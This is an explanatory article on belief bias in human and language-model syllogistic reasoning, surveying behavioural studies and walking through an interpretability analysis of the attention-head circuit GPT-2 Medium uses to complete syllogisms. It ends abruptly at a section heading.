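# Circuit-level analysis of belief bias in transformers' syllogistic reasoning

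## What is belief bias, and how can it be traced inside a transformer?

Belief bias is the tendency to let the plausibility of a conclusion affect judgements of whether an argument is valid. People tend to accept invalid arguments for conclusions they believe and to reject valid arguments for conclusions they find absurd. Psychologists have studied the effect since at least the 1920s, mostly with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Since 2022, researchers have also documented it in large language models, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word.

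Most of these networks use the transformer architecture, and anyone with a copy of the model can read and change its intermediate results, which nobody can do with a person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, have therefore begun to look for the source of belief bias inside the model. They want to know whether a model contains a procedure that draws conclusions from an argument's form alone and, if so, why plausibility still sways the answer.

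### Syllogisms and validity

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which together relate three terms. Each statement is one of four types, which logicians label with letters: "all X are Y" (A), "no X are Y" (E), "some X are Y" (I) and "some X are not Y" (O). The conclusion has a subject, s, and a predicate, p. The middle term, m, occurs in both premises but not in the conclusion, and links s to p. A syllogism's mood is the list of its statement types. Its figure is the placement of the middle term, which can be the subject or predicate of each premise, giving four figures. With four types for each premise and four figures, there are 64 possible premise pairs.

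The best-known form of syllogism has mood AAA and figure 1, and medieval logicians named it Barbara: all men are humans, all humans are mortal, therefore all men are mortal. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) built their analysis of a small language model on this form in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. Another of their examples is: all pilots are people, all people are blond, therefore all pilots are blond. This argument is just as valid even though its second premise is false, because validity means only that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

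### The human experiments

The standard design, which varies validity and believability independently, comes from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic read short passages written like current affairs articles, each with two premises embedded in it, and said whether a given conclusion followed. The experimenters told them to treat everything in the passage as true. Each conclusion used a pair of terms that makes a believable sentence in one order and an unbelievable one in the other. The table gives one example for each combination of validity and believability, and the percentage of participants who accepted such arguments in three experiments, with 24, 64 and 32 participants.

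| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92 | 66 | 67 |
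| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted 92% of believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. Logic still mattered, since participants accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when the argument was valid. Belief had a larger effect on invalid arguments, where it changed acceptance by 84 percentage points, than on valid ones, where the change was 46. The same asymmetry appeared in the other two experiments, although in the third it fell just short of statistical significance.

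Evans and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the bias. People often misread "all A are B" as "all B are A", so the premises were all of types E and I, which mean the same when their terms are swapped. The bias persisted in the second experiment when one group saw the premises without the passage, and in the third when the instructions stressed repeatedly that "yes" was the right answer only if the conclusion followed from the given information. A valid argument with a false conclusion normally has a false premise, so a reader may be reacting to the premise rather than the conclusion. This confound is harder to remove, and it also arises in work on language models, where some datasets vary the truth of the premises.

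Some participants thought aloud as they worked. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, those who mentioned only the conclusion answered in line with belief 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion. Evans and colleagues thought these reports partly reflected the real basis for the answers and were partly rationalisation after the fact. Individual participants also did not consistently follow either logic or belief. Of the 16 who accepted one valid but unbelievable syllogism in the third experiment, 9 accepted another of the same kind in a different figure; of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. Evans and colleagues concluded that logical and non-logical processes compete within a single person.

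### The same bias in language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to language models, using newly written items that the models could not have seen in training. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), covers Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three PaLM 2 models. All of them, like the human participants, judged syllogisms more accurately when plausibility and validity agreed. Their main error, as in humans, was accepting a conclusion because it was plausible. Items that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. Including a few worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy somewhat but did not remove the effect.

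Those models are now several generations old. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on 160 syllogisms. They measured how much more accurate each model was on items where validity and plausibility agree than on conflict items, where they disagree. GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6 had gaps below 2 percentage points, while Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, at 46.9 points. More accurate models generally had smaller gaps, though the least accurate one, Llama 3.2 1B, had a gap of only 20.8 points. Two models had negative gaps, meaning they were more accurate on conflict items.

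The large gaps need careful interpretation, because a model's overall tendency to accept or reject syllogisms can produce a gap by itself. Half of the 160 items replace real words with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues count the conclusions of these items as unbelievable, so unbelievable items outnumber believable ones by about three to one. A program that answered "incorrect" to every item would get 78% of the agreeing items right and 26% of the conflict items, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing that, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms. Its published precision and recall imply that a model with the same overall rejection rate and no sensitivity to plausibility would show a gap of about 43 points, so most of Llama's 46.9-point gap may come from its tendency to reject syllogisms. Gemma 3 27B accepts too many, which alone would produce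 a gap of about −25, so its measured −13.7 is not evidence that it prefers implausible conclusions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports similar fixed answer tendencies in most of the models it covers, on a different kind of inference, and notes that overall accuracy conceals them. This problem doesn't affect the near-zero gaps at the top of the table, because those four models make hardly any errors.

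*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measures belief bias more cleanly, using 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 premise pairs and contain no nonsense words. Its bias score is the average of two differences in accuracy, the advantage of plausible conclusions on valid arguments and the advantage of implausible conclusions on invalid ones. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had to answer at once, it judged 100% of valid arguments correctly if the conclusion was plausible but only 61% if it was implausible. On invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98% for implausible conclusions and 68% for plausible ones. Its bias score was therefore 35 points. The same formula gives 65, 39 and 50 points for the three experiments by Evans and colleagues, so the model was slightly less biased than the least biased human group, although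 the materials differed.

The models' bias resembles people's in direction more than in detail. Plausibility affected Qwen2.5-32B by 39 points on valid arguments and 31 on invalid ones, and Qwen3-14B by 36 and 6, whereas it affected people more on invalid arguments. Both models also lost most of the bias when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). The average effect of plausibility fell from 35 to 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 1 in Qwen3-14B.

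Belief bias therefore varies across language models. It is strong in some small and mid-sized models that answer directly, and nearly absent in the best models on standard items. It remains a problem for engineers, and teams in a shared task at the SemEval-2026 competition tried to reduce it. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a team's score was its system's accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the measured content effect, the general term for any influence of subject matter on reasoning.

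### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that starts out as a representation of the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

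Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because every component adds its output to the stream, researchers can measure how much each one contributed and in what direction. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Together, the logits determine how probable each token is to come next. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of how strongly the model favors one token over the other.

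Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Each layer has several, and "head 11.10" means head 10 in layer 11. What a head adds at position i is

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The attention weights a<sub>ij</sub> are positive, sum to one, and determine which earlier positions the head reads from. The matrices W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub> determine how the head transforms that information before adding it to the stream. Mixing up these two roles causes a good deal of confusion in the field. A head can attend strongly to a word and add a vector to the stream that makes the same word less likely as output. The central head in the circuit that Kim and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, does this.

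Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately and do not move information between positions. Many researchers regard them as a main store of factual associations.

An induction head is an attention head that, when a token occurs for the second time, attends to whatever followed its first occurrence. This helps a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Every syllogism repeats its middle term, so induction heads are bound to be active on syllogisms whether or not the model is reasoning logically.

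The logit lens is a way to inspect a transformer's computation before it finishes. Researchers take the residual stream at a middle layer, or the output of a single head, and convert it into logits, as the model normally does only at the end. The logits show which words that vector would favour or suppress if nothing further happened to it. They are an approximation because later layers do act on the vector.

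### Changing the computation

Attention weights and the logit lens show activity inside a model, but a component can be active without affecting the answer. Researchers test whether it does by intervening, mainly with activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. Suppose the input is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the correct next token is C and a likely wrong one is the middle term B. Researchers measure the logit of C minus the logit of B.

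In the clean run the model processes this input and the researchers store all the internal activations. In the corrupted run they alter the input so that the inference breaks, for instance by changing the second B to D. The premises then no longer connect, and the preference should move towards B. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted input again, except that the researchers overwrite the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run. If the preference for C returns, that component carries information on which the correct answer depends. The usual score is

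$$S = \frac{\delta_{\text{patched}} - \delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\delta_{\text{clean}} - \delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where δ is the logit difference. To take invented numbers: if the clean run gives +2.0, the corrupted run −1.0 and the patched run +0.5, the score is 1.5 divided by 3.0, or 0.5, and the component restores half of what the corruption destroyed. A score of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and a negative score means that it pushed the answer further towards B.

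The components that patching identifies depend on the choice of corruption. Changing only the second middle term isolates components that respond to the link between the premises. Kim and colleagues also replaced all the letters while still measuring the preference between the original C and B. This corruption instead isolates the heads that carry the identity of particular letters to the end of the sentence.

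Mean ablation, a cruder method, replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs, so the component no longer contributes anything specific to the current input. (Setting the output to zero would be simpler, but later layers might then receive vectors unlike any they normally process.) Kim and colleagues use mean ablation to test whether a set of heads is a circuit. They count the set as necessary if performance falls when they ablate it, and as sufficient if performance survives when they ablate every other head. They leave all the MLP layers running in both tests, so "sufficient" here means sufficient with the help of those layers.

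Researchers use two other methods to study information rather than components. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether an argument is valid, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the model may never use it. Steering tests whether the information affects the model's output. Bertolazzi and colleagues average the activations at the last token over the cases that a model labels "valid", subtract the average over those it labels "invalid", and add the resulting vector to the activations while the model works on a new argument. If the model's verdict flips, the vector has some control over the output. Other groups have steered models to reduce belief bias, with uneven success.

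### Three accounts of the bias

Behaviour alone cannot show what causes the bias. Qwen2.5-32B gets four in ten valid but implausible syllogisms wrong. It may have made the correct inference but had something else outweigh it, it may never have distinguished "valid" from "true", or it may have made no inference at all. Each explanation has defenders, and each implies something different about the inside of the model.

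The override account holds that the model makes an intact inference from logical form, but components that carry world knowledge outweigh it. Evans and colleagues took a similar view of people. In the revised version of their preprint, Lampinen and colleagues suggested that a language model might have learned a mechanism that arbitrates between the intuitive and the logical answer, and called for work to find it. Kim and colleagues argue that a content-independent circuit exists and that additional attention heads with commonsense knowledge interfere with it, an effect they call "contamination". They do not claim that the circuit contains general logical rules.

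If this is right, the heads that complete a syllogism made of letters should also be necessary when the terms are real words. A separate group of heads should become active only with real words and push towards the plausible answer. Ablating that group should improve accuracy on conflict items without affecting accuracy on letter syllogisms. A probe should also find the correct verdict at some middle layer, even on items where the model's final answer is wrong. This last prediction is the most telling because, if the probe found no trace of the correct verdict on those items, it would be hard to tell whether the model's inference was overridden or never happened.

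Bertolazzi and colleagues propose the entanglement account, which holds that a model represents "valid" and "plausible" in partly the same way, as nearby directions in its activation space, so there is no clean validity signal to override. If so, the steering vector for validity should resemble the one for plausibility, and models in which the two vectors are more alike should show more bias. Adding a vector derived from plain true-or-false judgements should change the model's verdicts on validity. A probe for validity should fail on exactly the items the model gets wrong, and ablating a few knowledge heads should not restore the correct answer.

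These two accounts may each hold in a different part of the same network. The middle layers could carry a signal based on logical form that merges with plausibility near the output, where the model has to produce a single word. Evidence from one layer or token position therefore supports few conclusions about the others.

The third possibility is that the model has no logical mechanism and only matches patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, defend a view of this kind for both people and models. They compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday causal questions and found that irrelevant details changed the answers of both. For example, people reasoned better about someone standing north of a distant city than about someone standing north of a painting, although the geometry is identical. They then located neurons that respond to a scenario's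 structure and others that respond to its specific content, and disturbed each kind. The content-sensitive neurons were mostly responsible for making the models' answers resemble people's.

That result bears on syllogisms only indirectly. The questions have no formally valid answer, and Studdiford and Lupyan measured similarity to human responses, not correctness. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than the human participants but resembled them less, so what makes a model human-like may differ from what makes it accurate. Studdiford and Lupyan also acknowledge the obvious alternative explanation, that an abstract competence exists but is only sometimes expressed.

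The pattern-matching account predicts that a circuit found on syllogisms with letters as terms relies on a surface cue, such as a repeated term. The circuit should work on argument forms where that cue points to the right answer and fail on the others, even if their logic is no harder. When the terms are real words, different sets of components should handle different subject matter, and no single set should be necessary for all of it.

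## How does GPT-2 Medium complete a syllogism made of letters?

To look for a procedure that works from form alone, Kim and colleagues began with syllogisms whose terms are single capital letters, since world knowledge doesn't favor one letter over another. In GPT-2 Medium, they found a small set of attention heads that together produce the correct completion. The central step is to lower the score of the middle term. They published the analysis as a preprint in 2024 and a revised version in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in 2025.

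### The task and the model

The prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the model has to supply the next token. Kim and colleagues compare only two candidates, the correct predicate C and the middle term B. They count an item as correct if the model gives C a higher probability than B, meaning the logit difference between C and B is positive. The criterion is lenient in one respect, because an item can count as correct even if some third token is more probable than either letter. But B is a strong competitor because the prompt already contains "All A are B", and a model that merely repeated that phrase would get every item wrong.

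The researchers chose the form Barbara because it is common in everyday language and so probably appeared often in the model's training data. To make the letter items, they drew sets of three letters at random and turned each set into six prompts, one for every way of assigning the letters to the roles of subject, middle term and predicate. They used all six because a language model may give certain letters high scores in every context. If C is such a letter, it raises the logit difference in prompts where it is the predicate and lowers it in prompts where it is the middle term, and over many prompts the two effects roughly cancel.

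The experiments use 90 letter prompts, in which each of the 26 letters appears in all three roles. Every prompt is 15 tokens long and has its terms in the same places, so the researchers can average what happens at a given position, such as that of the predicate, across the whole set. (The letters A, B and C below stand for the subject, middle term and predicate of any such prompt.)

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-2 Medium, the second smallest, scored on average more than five times as high as the smallest across the letter items and two sets of real-word items. Kim and colleagues chose Medium as a compromise between ability and size. It has 24 layers with 16 heads each, 384 heads in all. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so the last layer is layer 23.

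Even so, GPT-2 Medium is not good at the task. It prefers the correct letter, C, on 67% of the letter items, while choosing randomly between the two letters would be right on 50%. The measurements of the circuit are averages over all the prompts, so they do not show what happens differently inside the model when it gets an item wrong.

### The circuit in outline

The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "are", so attention heads have to move information about the letters to that position. Kim and colleagues divide what these heads do into four phases.

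In the first phase, called long induction, a few heads find the earlier occurrence of "A are" and copy the letter that followed it, B, so the model at first leans towards the wrong answer. In the duplication phase, induction heads at the second B respond to the earlier occurrence of B. In the suppression phase, head 11.10 moves information from the second B to the position of C and writes a vector there that lowers the score of B. Finally, mover heads, which carry information about the terms to the last token, bring the contents of C's position there, and the model's preference shifts from B to C.

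| Heads | Position where they write | Position they attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Second B | Full stop after the first B | Signal the repetition of B to head 11.10 |
| 11.10 | C | Second B | Lowers B |
| 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Last token | First B | Raise B |
| 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Last token | C | Raise C |
| 19.1 | Last token | Second B and A | Lowers B |
| 17.2, 23.10 | Last token | No clear focus | Raise B |

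These 14 heads are less than 4% of the model's total. (The published paper, like the preprint, calls one of them 11.11 in a single sentence. Its list of heads and its appendix both have 11.1, so 11.11 is probably a misprint.)

The phases are not numbered strictly in layer order. The heads that register the repetition are in layers 5 to 7, below the heads that copy B in layers 9 to 12. Some heads also continue to favour B after the suppression, including two in layers 17 and 23. The circuit is better understood as two opposed groups of heads whose effects add up in the residual stream, where the total favours C on average. Kim and colleagues describe it as an internal error correction mechanism, and contrast it with the way a human expert would apply rules of inference.

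### How the circuit suppresses the middle term

The first evidence for the suppression comes from the corruption that changes only the second middle term, for instance from B to D. When Kim and colleagues patched one head at a time, heads 11.10 and 19.1 stood out for restoring the preference for C.

They then patched the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, restoring the original vector helped at the second middle term, the only token that differs between the two prompts. In later layers, it helped at the position of C instead. Information about the middle term must therefore have moved from the second middle term's position to C's, and head 11.10 had its strong patching score in exactly the layers where this shift occurred.

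If head 11.10 moves this information, C should attend to the second B. C does attend to it more than to any other position, with an average weight of 0.15 (plus or minus 0.07). This is weak evidence on its own, because C is the ninth token, and attention spread evenly over the tokens up to that point would already give each one a weight of roughly 0.1. Most of the evidence has to come from the patching results.

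#### Where head 11.10 gets its signal

Ordinary activation patching cannot show which earlier heads supply head 11.10, because a change to one head alters the input of everything after it. Researchers separate these effects with path patching, a more selective method that measures how much one head influences the output through another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe it as a sequence of four runs. Applied to heads 6.1 and 11.10, the procedure is as follows:

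1. Run the model on the intact prompt and store all activations.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the intact prompt again, but give head 6.1 its output from the corrupted prompt. Hold the other later heads at their stored values and let only head 11.10 recompute its output.
4. Run the intact prompt once more, replacing only the output of head 11.10 with the recomputed one, and measure how far the preference for C falls.

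The drop in the last run measures how much of head 6.1's influence passes through head 11.10. Using this measure, Kim and colleagues found that head 11.10 depends strongly on heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2. They identified these four as induction heads from their attention patterns.

An induction head relies on an earlier head, called a previous-token head, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The full stop after the first B therefore holds information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head matches the letter to that information and attends to the full stop. In the corrupted prompt, the letter at this position is D, which has not occurred before, so the induction head has nothing to match.

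What the induction heads pass on is less clear. Kim and colleagues think the full stop probably holds information about the first B, which would mean that head 11.10 gathers information about both occurrences of the middle term at the position of C. Earlier work on a similar circuit suggests an alternative. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that introduce two people, say Matthew and Robert, and end with words like "Robert gave a ring to". The right answer is Matthew, the name that occurs only once. There too, induction heads attend from the repeated name to the token after its first mention, while other heads attend to the first mention itself. Both groups feed a third group of heads, which suppress the repeated name.

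Wang and colleagues tested what these heads transmit by replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same places. The replacement had less than 8% of the effect of patching the suppressing heads, so the signal mostly carried the position of the repeated name and very little about which name it was. The same could be true of the syllogism circuit. B's identity is already available at the second B, so head 11.10 might need only a signal that this letter is a repeat. Changing B to D cannot show whether the signal marks a repeat or identifies the letter, because it removes the repetition and changes the letter at the same time.

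#### What head 11.10 writes

Attention and patching show that head 11.10 moves something useful from B to C. To find out what, Kim and colleagues applied a form of the logit lens to the head's weights:

$$W_E\, W_V\, W_O\, W_U$$

The matrix W<sub>E</sub> turns a token into its initial vector, W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub> apply the head's own transformation, and W<sub>U</sub> converts the result into logits. The product of these matrices gives how much attending to any token would raise or lower the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For the 26 capital letters, this is a 26-by-26 grid whose diagonal shows how attending to each letter changes that letter's own logit.

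For head 11.10 the diagonal is clearly negative, so when the head attends to a letter, such as B, it lowers that letter's score. The calculation uses only the model's weights and no prompt, so the result does not depend on particular syllogisms. The method is approximate because it leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a head. It also uses each letter's initial vector, whereas the vector at the second B has passed through eleven layers before it reaches head 11.10.

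Head 11.10 writes its vector at the position of C, but the model predicts the missing word from the last token, six positions later. The suppression therefore affects the answer only if other heads carry it to the last token. Kim and colleagues state this condition, and in their next experiments they look for heads that could meet it.

### How the letters reach the last token

For this purpose the researchers used the corruption that replaces every letter, producing a prompt such as "All F are G. All G are H. Therefore, all F are", which contains neither B nor C. An activation from the original prompt carries information in favour of C if inserting it raises the logit difference between C and B, and in favour of B if inserting it lowers the difference.

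Patching the residual stream in this way gave the highest positive score at the position of C and the most negative scores at the two positions of B, as expected, since each position holds information about its own letter. The result at the last token is more informative. Effects in favour of B begin there around layer 10, and effects in favour of C only around layer 14. The model thus moves towards the wrong letter before the right one, as it must if the error-correction description is correct.

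#### Selecting the mover heads

To find the heads responsible, Kim and colleagues patched each head's values, which are the vectors it takes from the positions it attends to. Changing all the letters leaves the terms in the same places, so the head's attention weights hardly change and nearly all of its effect must come through the values. The researchers can also patch the values one position at a time to find where the head gets its information.

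They describe each head with two numbers. One is its overall patching score S, which is positive if the head favours C. The other compares its sources:

$$\text{PPD} = |S_p| - |S_{m_1} + S_{m_2}|$$

Here S<sub>p</sub> is the score from patching the values at C, and the other two terms are the scores from patching at the first and second B. The difference is positive if the head uses mainly information from C and negative if it uses mainly information from B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head scores 0.02 at C, 0.05 at the first B and 0.13 at the second. Overall, the head favours C, but its PPD is 0.02 − (0.05 + 0.13) = −0.16. The head favours C using mainly information from B, which suggests that it makes B less likely.

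The signs of the two numbers give four possible types of head. A head that favours C may copy C or suppress B, and a head that favours B may copy B or suppress C. These are only candidate roles, and the researchers also examined where each head attends.

To keep the circuit small, they included only heads whose score was unusually large in either direction:

$$|S_h| > \mu + 2\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all the heads. Nine of the 384 passed. Three copy C (14.14, 15.14 and 18.12), one suppresses B (19.1), and five copy B (9.9, 11.1, 12.1, 17.2 and 23.10). None suppresses C. A threshold of this kind finds outliers, and it would miss a large number of heads that each had a small effect in the same direction. Ablation can reveal whether such heads matter.

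Head 19.1 is the only head that stood out under both corruptions. It attends from the last token to the second B and to A, so it can lower B's score without another head carrying its output. The three heads that copy C attend strongly to C's position, where head 11.10 has already written its vector against B. They could carry that vector along with the information about C, but this is inferred from where they attend. Kim and colleagues use path patching to trace the inputs to head 11.10, but they do not describe a corresponding test of its output.

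#### The pull towards B

Heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 attend from the last token, "are", to the first B, which explains why the model initially favours B over the correct answer, C. These heads appear to match the sequence "A are", which has occurred only once before and was followed by B. A simple induction head would match only "are", which has occurred twice before, once followed by B and once by C, so it would not favour either letter. Kim and colleagues call the longer match "long induction", and think that previous-token heads in lower layers, such as 8.1, make it possible.

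This tendency is useful in most text, because a phrase that begins like an earlier one often continues like it. In Barbara it always gives the wrong letter, because the conclusion starts with the same words as the first premise but must have a different predicate.

The other two heads that favour B, 17.2 and 23.10, spread their attention more widely, and their role is less obvious. Since 23.10 is in the last layer, no later head can correct its output.

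### The same heads in other tasks

Independent work supports the roles of two of these heads. Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium on two tasks unrelated to syllogisms. One was the task with the repeated name. In the other, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks a question such as "What color is the pencil?"

Head 19.1 is the most important head in the name task. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, much as it does with the middle term of a syllogism. In the colour task it is almost inactive and directs most of its attention to the first token of the prompt, as heads that contribute little often do. The model always names one of the three colours in the question, but it answers only 49.6% of the questions correctly.

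Merullo and colleagues then forced head 19.1 to split its attention between the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 78.1%. This is stronger evidence of suppression than the syllogism experiments provide for the same head, because the researchers controlled what it attended to and the answers changed as predicted. When they redirected three more heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) in the same way, accuracy reached 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

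Head 15.14 also has the same role in all three tasks. It copies the correct name in the name task and is the most important copying head in the colour task. Kim and colleagues found that it copies C in the syllogism task.

The correspondence is only partial. The three further heads in the name task stop later heads from copying the repeated name by changing where those heads attend. Head 11.10 is not one of them, and the evidence suggests that it works differently, by writing a vector that makes the letter itself less likely. Merullo and colleagues also do not list the other heads that copy C, 14.14 and 18.12, among the copying heads they identify by number, although they report that many heads in the last third of the model do some copying. At least part of the syllogism circuit, then, consists of heads that the model uses whenever it has to choose between several words in the prompt.

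### Removing the circuit and isolating it

Kim and colleagues used mean ablation, in steps, to test whether the heads that affect the answer are the ones that matter most and whether they are enough on their own. Showing that the heads affect the answer does not establish either claim.

To test whether the circuit is necessary, they started from the whole model and ablated the circuit's heads one after another, beginning with the layers nearest the output. After each step they measured the average logit difference. To test whether it is sufficient, they started with the heads ablated and restored the circuit's heads one by one, beginning with the earliest layers. If H<sub>k</sub> is the set of heads ablated or restored after k steps, and 𝒜 is the set of all the model's attention heads, the two measurements are

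$$\text{necessity: } \mathbb{E}_x\big[\delta(x;\, M \setminus H_k)\big] \qquad \text{sufficiency: } \mathbb{E}_x\big[\delta(x;\, M \setminus (\mathcal{A} \setminus H_k))\big]$$

where M is the model, the backslash means "with these heads ablated", and δ is the logit difference between C and B on prompt x. Performance fell consistently as the researchers removed the circuit's heads. When only the circuit's heads were active, it returned to the level of the whole model.

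The appendix defines the sufficiency test slightly differently, with the circuit's heads in place of 𝒜. Read literally, that formula would leave every head outside the circuit running, so the last step would be the unaltered model and performance would always recover. The main text describes a stricter test, and the results indicate that the researchers used it, because performance failed to recover on one of their sets of real-word syllogisms. That would have been impossible with the appendix's formula.

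These tests are stronger evidence for the circuit as a whole than for each head in it. Early heads act partly through later ones, so the apparent contribution of head 11.10 depends on whether the heads that copy from C's position are still working when the researchers remove 11.10. Five of the heads favour B, and removing one of those alone would probably help the model. They belong in the circuit because they influence the answer, and a description that left them out would make the model look better at the task than it is.

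Sufficiency has a narrow meaning here too. The logit difference is an average, so the isolated circuit could match the whole model's value while getting different items right. Ablated heads also still contribute their average output. Because every prompt has the same layout, that average can include information common to all of them, such as that the next token is a letter. The circuit then only has to supply which letter is correct for each prompt.

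Kim and colleagues also tested whether the circuit depends on the exact wording. In one version they replaced the letters with numbers, and in another they changed "All ... are" to an equivalent such as "Each ... is". The circuit remained necessary and sufficient in both. The output grid for head 11.10 covered only capital letters, so the result with numbers suggests that the mechanism extends to other kinds of token. The result with the changed wording makes it unlikely that the heads respond specifically to "all" and "are". However, both versions keep the order of the terms, and the middle term is still the one that occurs twice before the conclusion begins.

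## Does the circuit perform logical inference or only suppress a repeated term?

Kim and colleagues conclude that language models learn "transferable content-independent reasoning mechanisms". The circuit works with any letters and also with numbers, which is good evidence for content independence. The word "reasoning" is harder to justify, because in every prompt the middle term occurs twice before the conclusion begins, while the correct answer occurs only once. A model could therefore get every item right by avoiding repeated terms, without reading "all", "some" or "no". The results on other forms of syllogism suggest that repetition explains much of what GPT-2 Medium does, but Kim and colleagues did not run the experiment that would settle the question.

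### The circuit on the other valid forms

Fifteen forms of syllogism are valid without assuming that any of the terms has members. Kim and colleagues tested the Barbara circuit on all of them, using letters as terms. The table shows whether the circuit's heads are necessary and sufficient for each form, and how often the model prefers the correct letter, C, to the middle term, B. The three-letter moods follow the traditional order, with the premise about the conclusion's subject second, but the prompts put that premise first.

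| Form | Premises; conclusion | Necessary | Sufficient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi (AII-3) | Some B are A; all B are C; some A are C | Yes | Yes | 0.84 |
| Disamis (IAI-3) | All B are A; some B are C; some A are C | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |
| Dimaris (IAI-4) | All B are A; some C are B; some A are C | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |
| Barbara (AAA-1) | All A are B; all B are C; all A are C | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
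| Celarent (EAE-1) | All A are B; no B are C; no A are C | Yes | No | 0.59 |
| Fresison (EIO-4) | Some B are A; no C are B; some A are not C | Yes | No | 0.53 |
| Ferison (EIO-3) | Some B are A; no B are C; some A are not C | Yes | No | 0.53 |
| Darii (AII-1) | Some A are B; all B are C; some A are C | Yes | Yes | 0.43 |
| Baroco (AOO-2) | Some A are not B; all C are B; some A are not C | No | No | 0.24 |
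| Camenes (AEE-4) | No B are A; all C are B; no A are C | No | No | 0.24 |
| Bocardo (OAO-3) | All B are A; some B are not C; some A are not C | Yes | No | 0.22 |
| Ferio (EIO-1) | Some A are B; no B are C; some A are not C | Yes | No | 0.18 |
| Festino (EIO-2) | Some A are B; no C are B; some A are not C | No | No | 0.09 |
| Cesare (EAE-2) | All A are B; no C are B; no A are C | No | No | 0.08 |
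| Camestres (AEE-2) | No A are B; all C are B; no A are C | No | No | 0.04 |

The model reaches 60% accuracy on four syllogistic forms, and the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for all four. Kim and colleagues found the circuit on one of the four, Barbara, and the other three show that the same heads matter when the quantifiers and the order of the terms change. Kim and colleagues infer that the circuit includes components crucial for syllogistic reasoning in general.

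Negation separates the forms more cleanly than accuracy does. The circuit is necessary and sufficient for all five forms without "no" or "not", but it is not sufficient for any of the ten forms that contain one of those words. The five include Darii, where the model is right only 43% of the time. The circuit can still be sufficient there because "sufficient" means that its heads reproduce the whole model's behaviour, including a preference for the wrong letter. A general procedure for syllogisms would also have to cover the ten forms with negation.

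The model is also worse than chance on eight of the fifteen forms, and on Camestres it prefers the middle term almost every time.

### Similar suppression in other models

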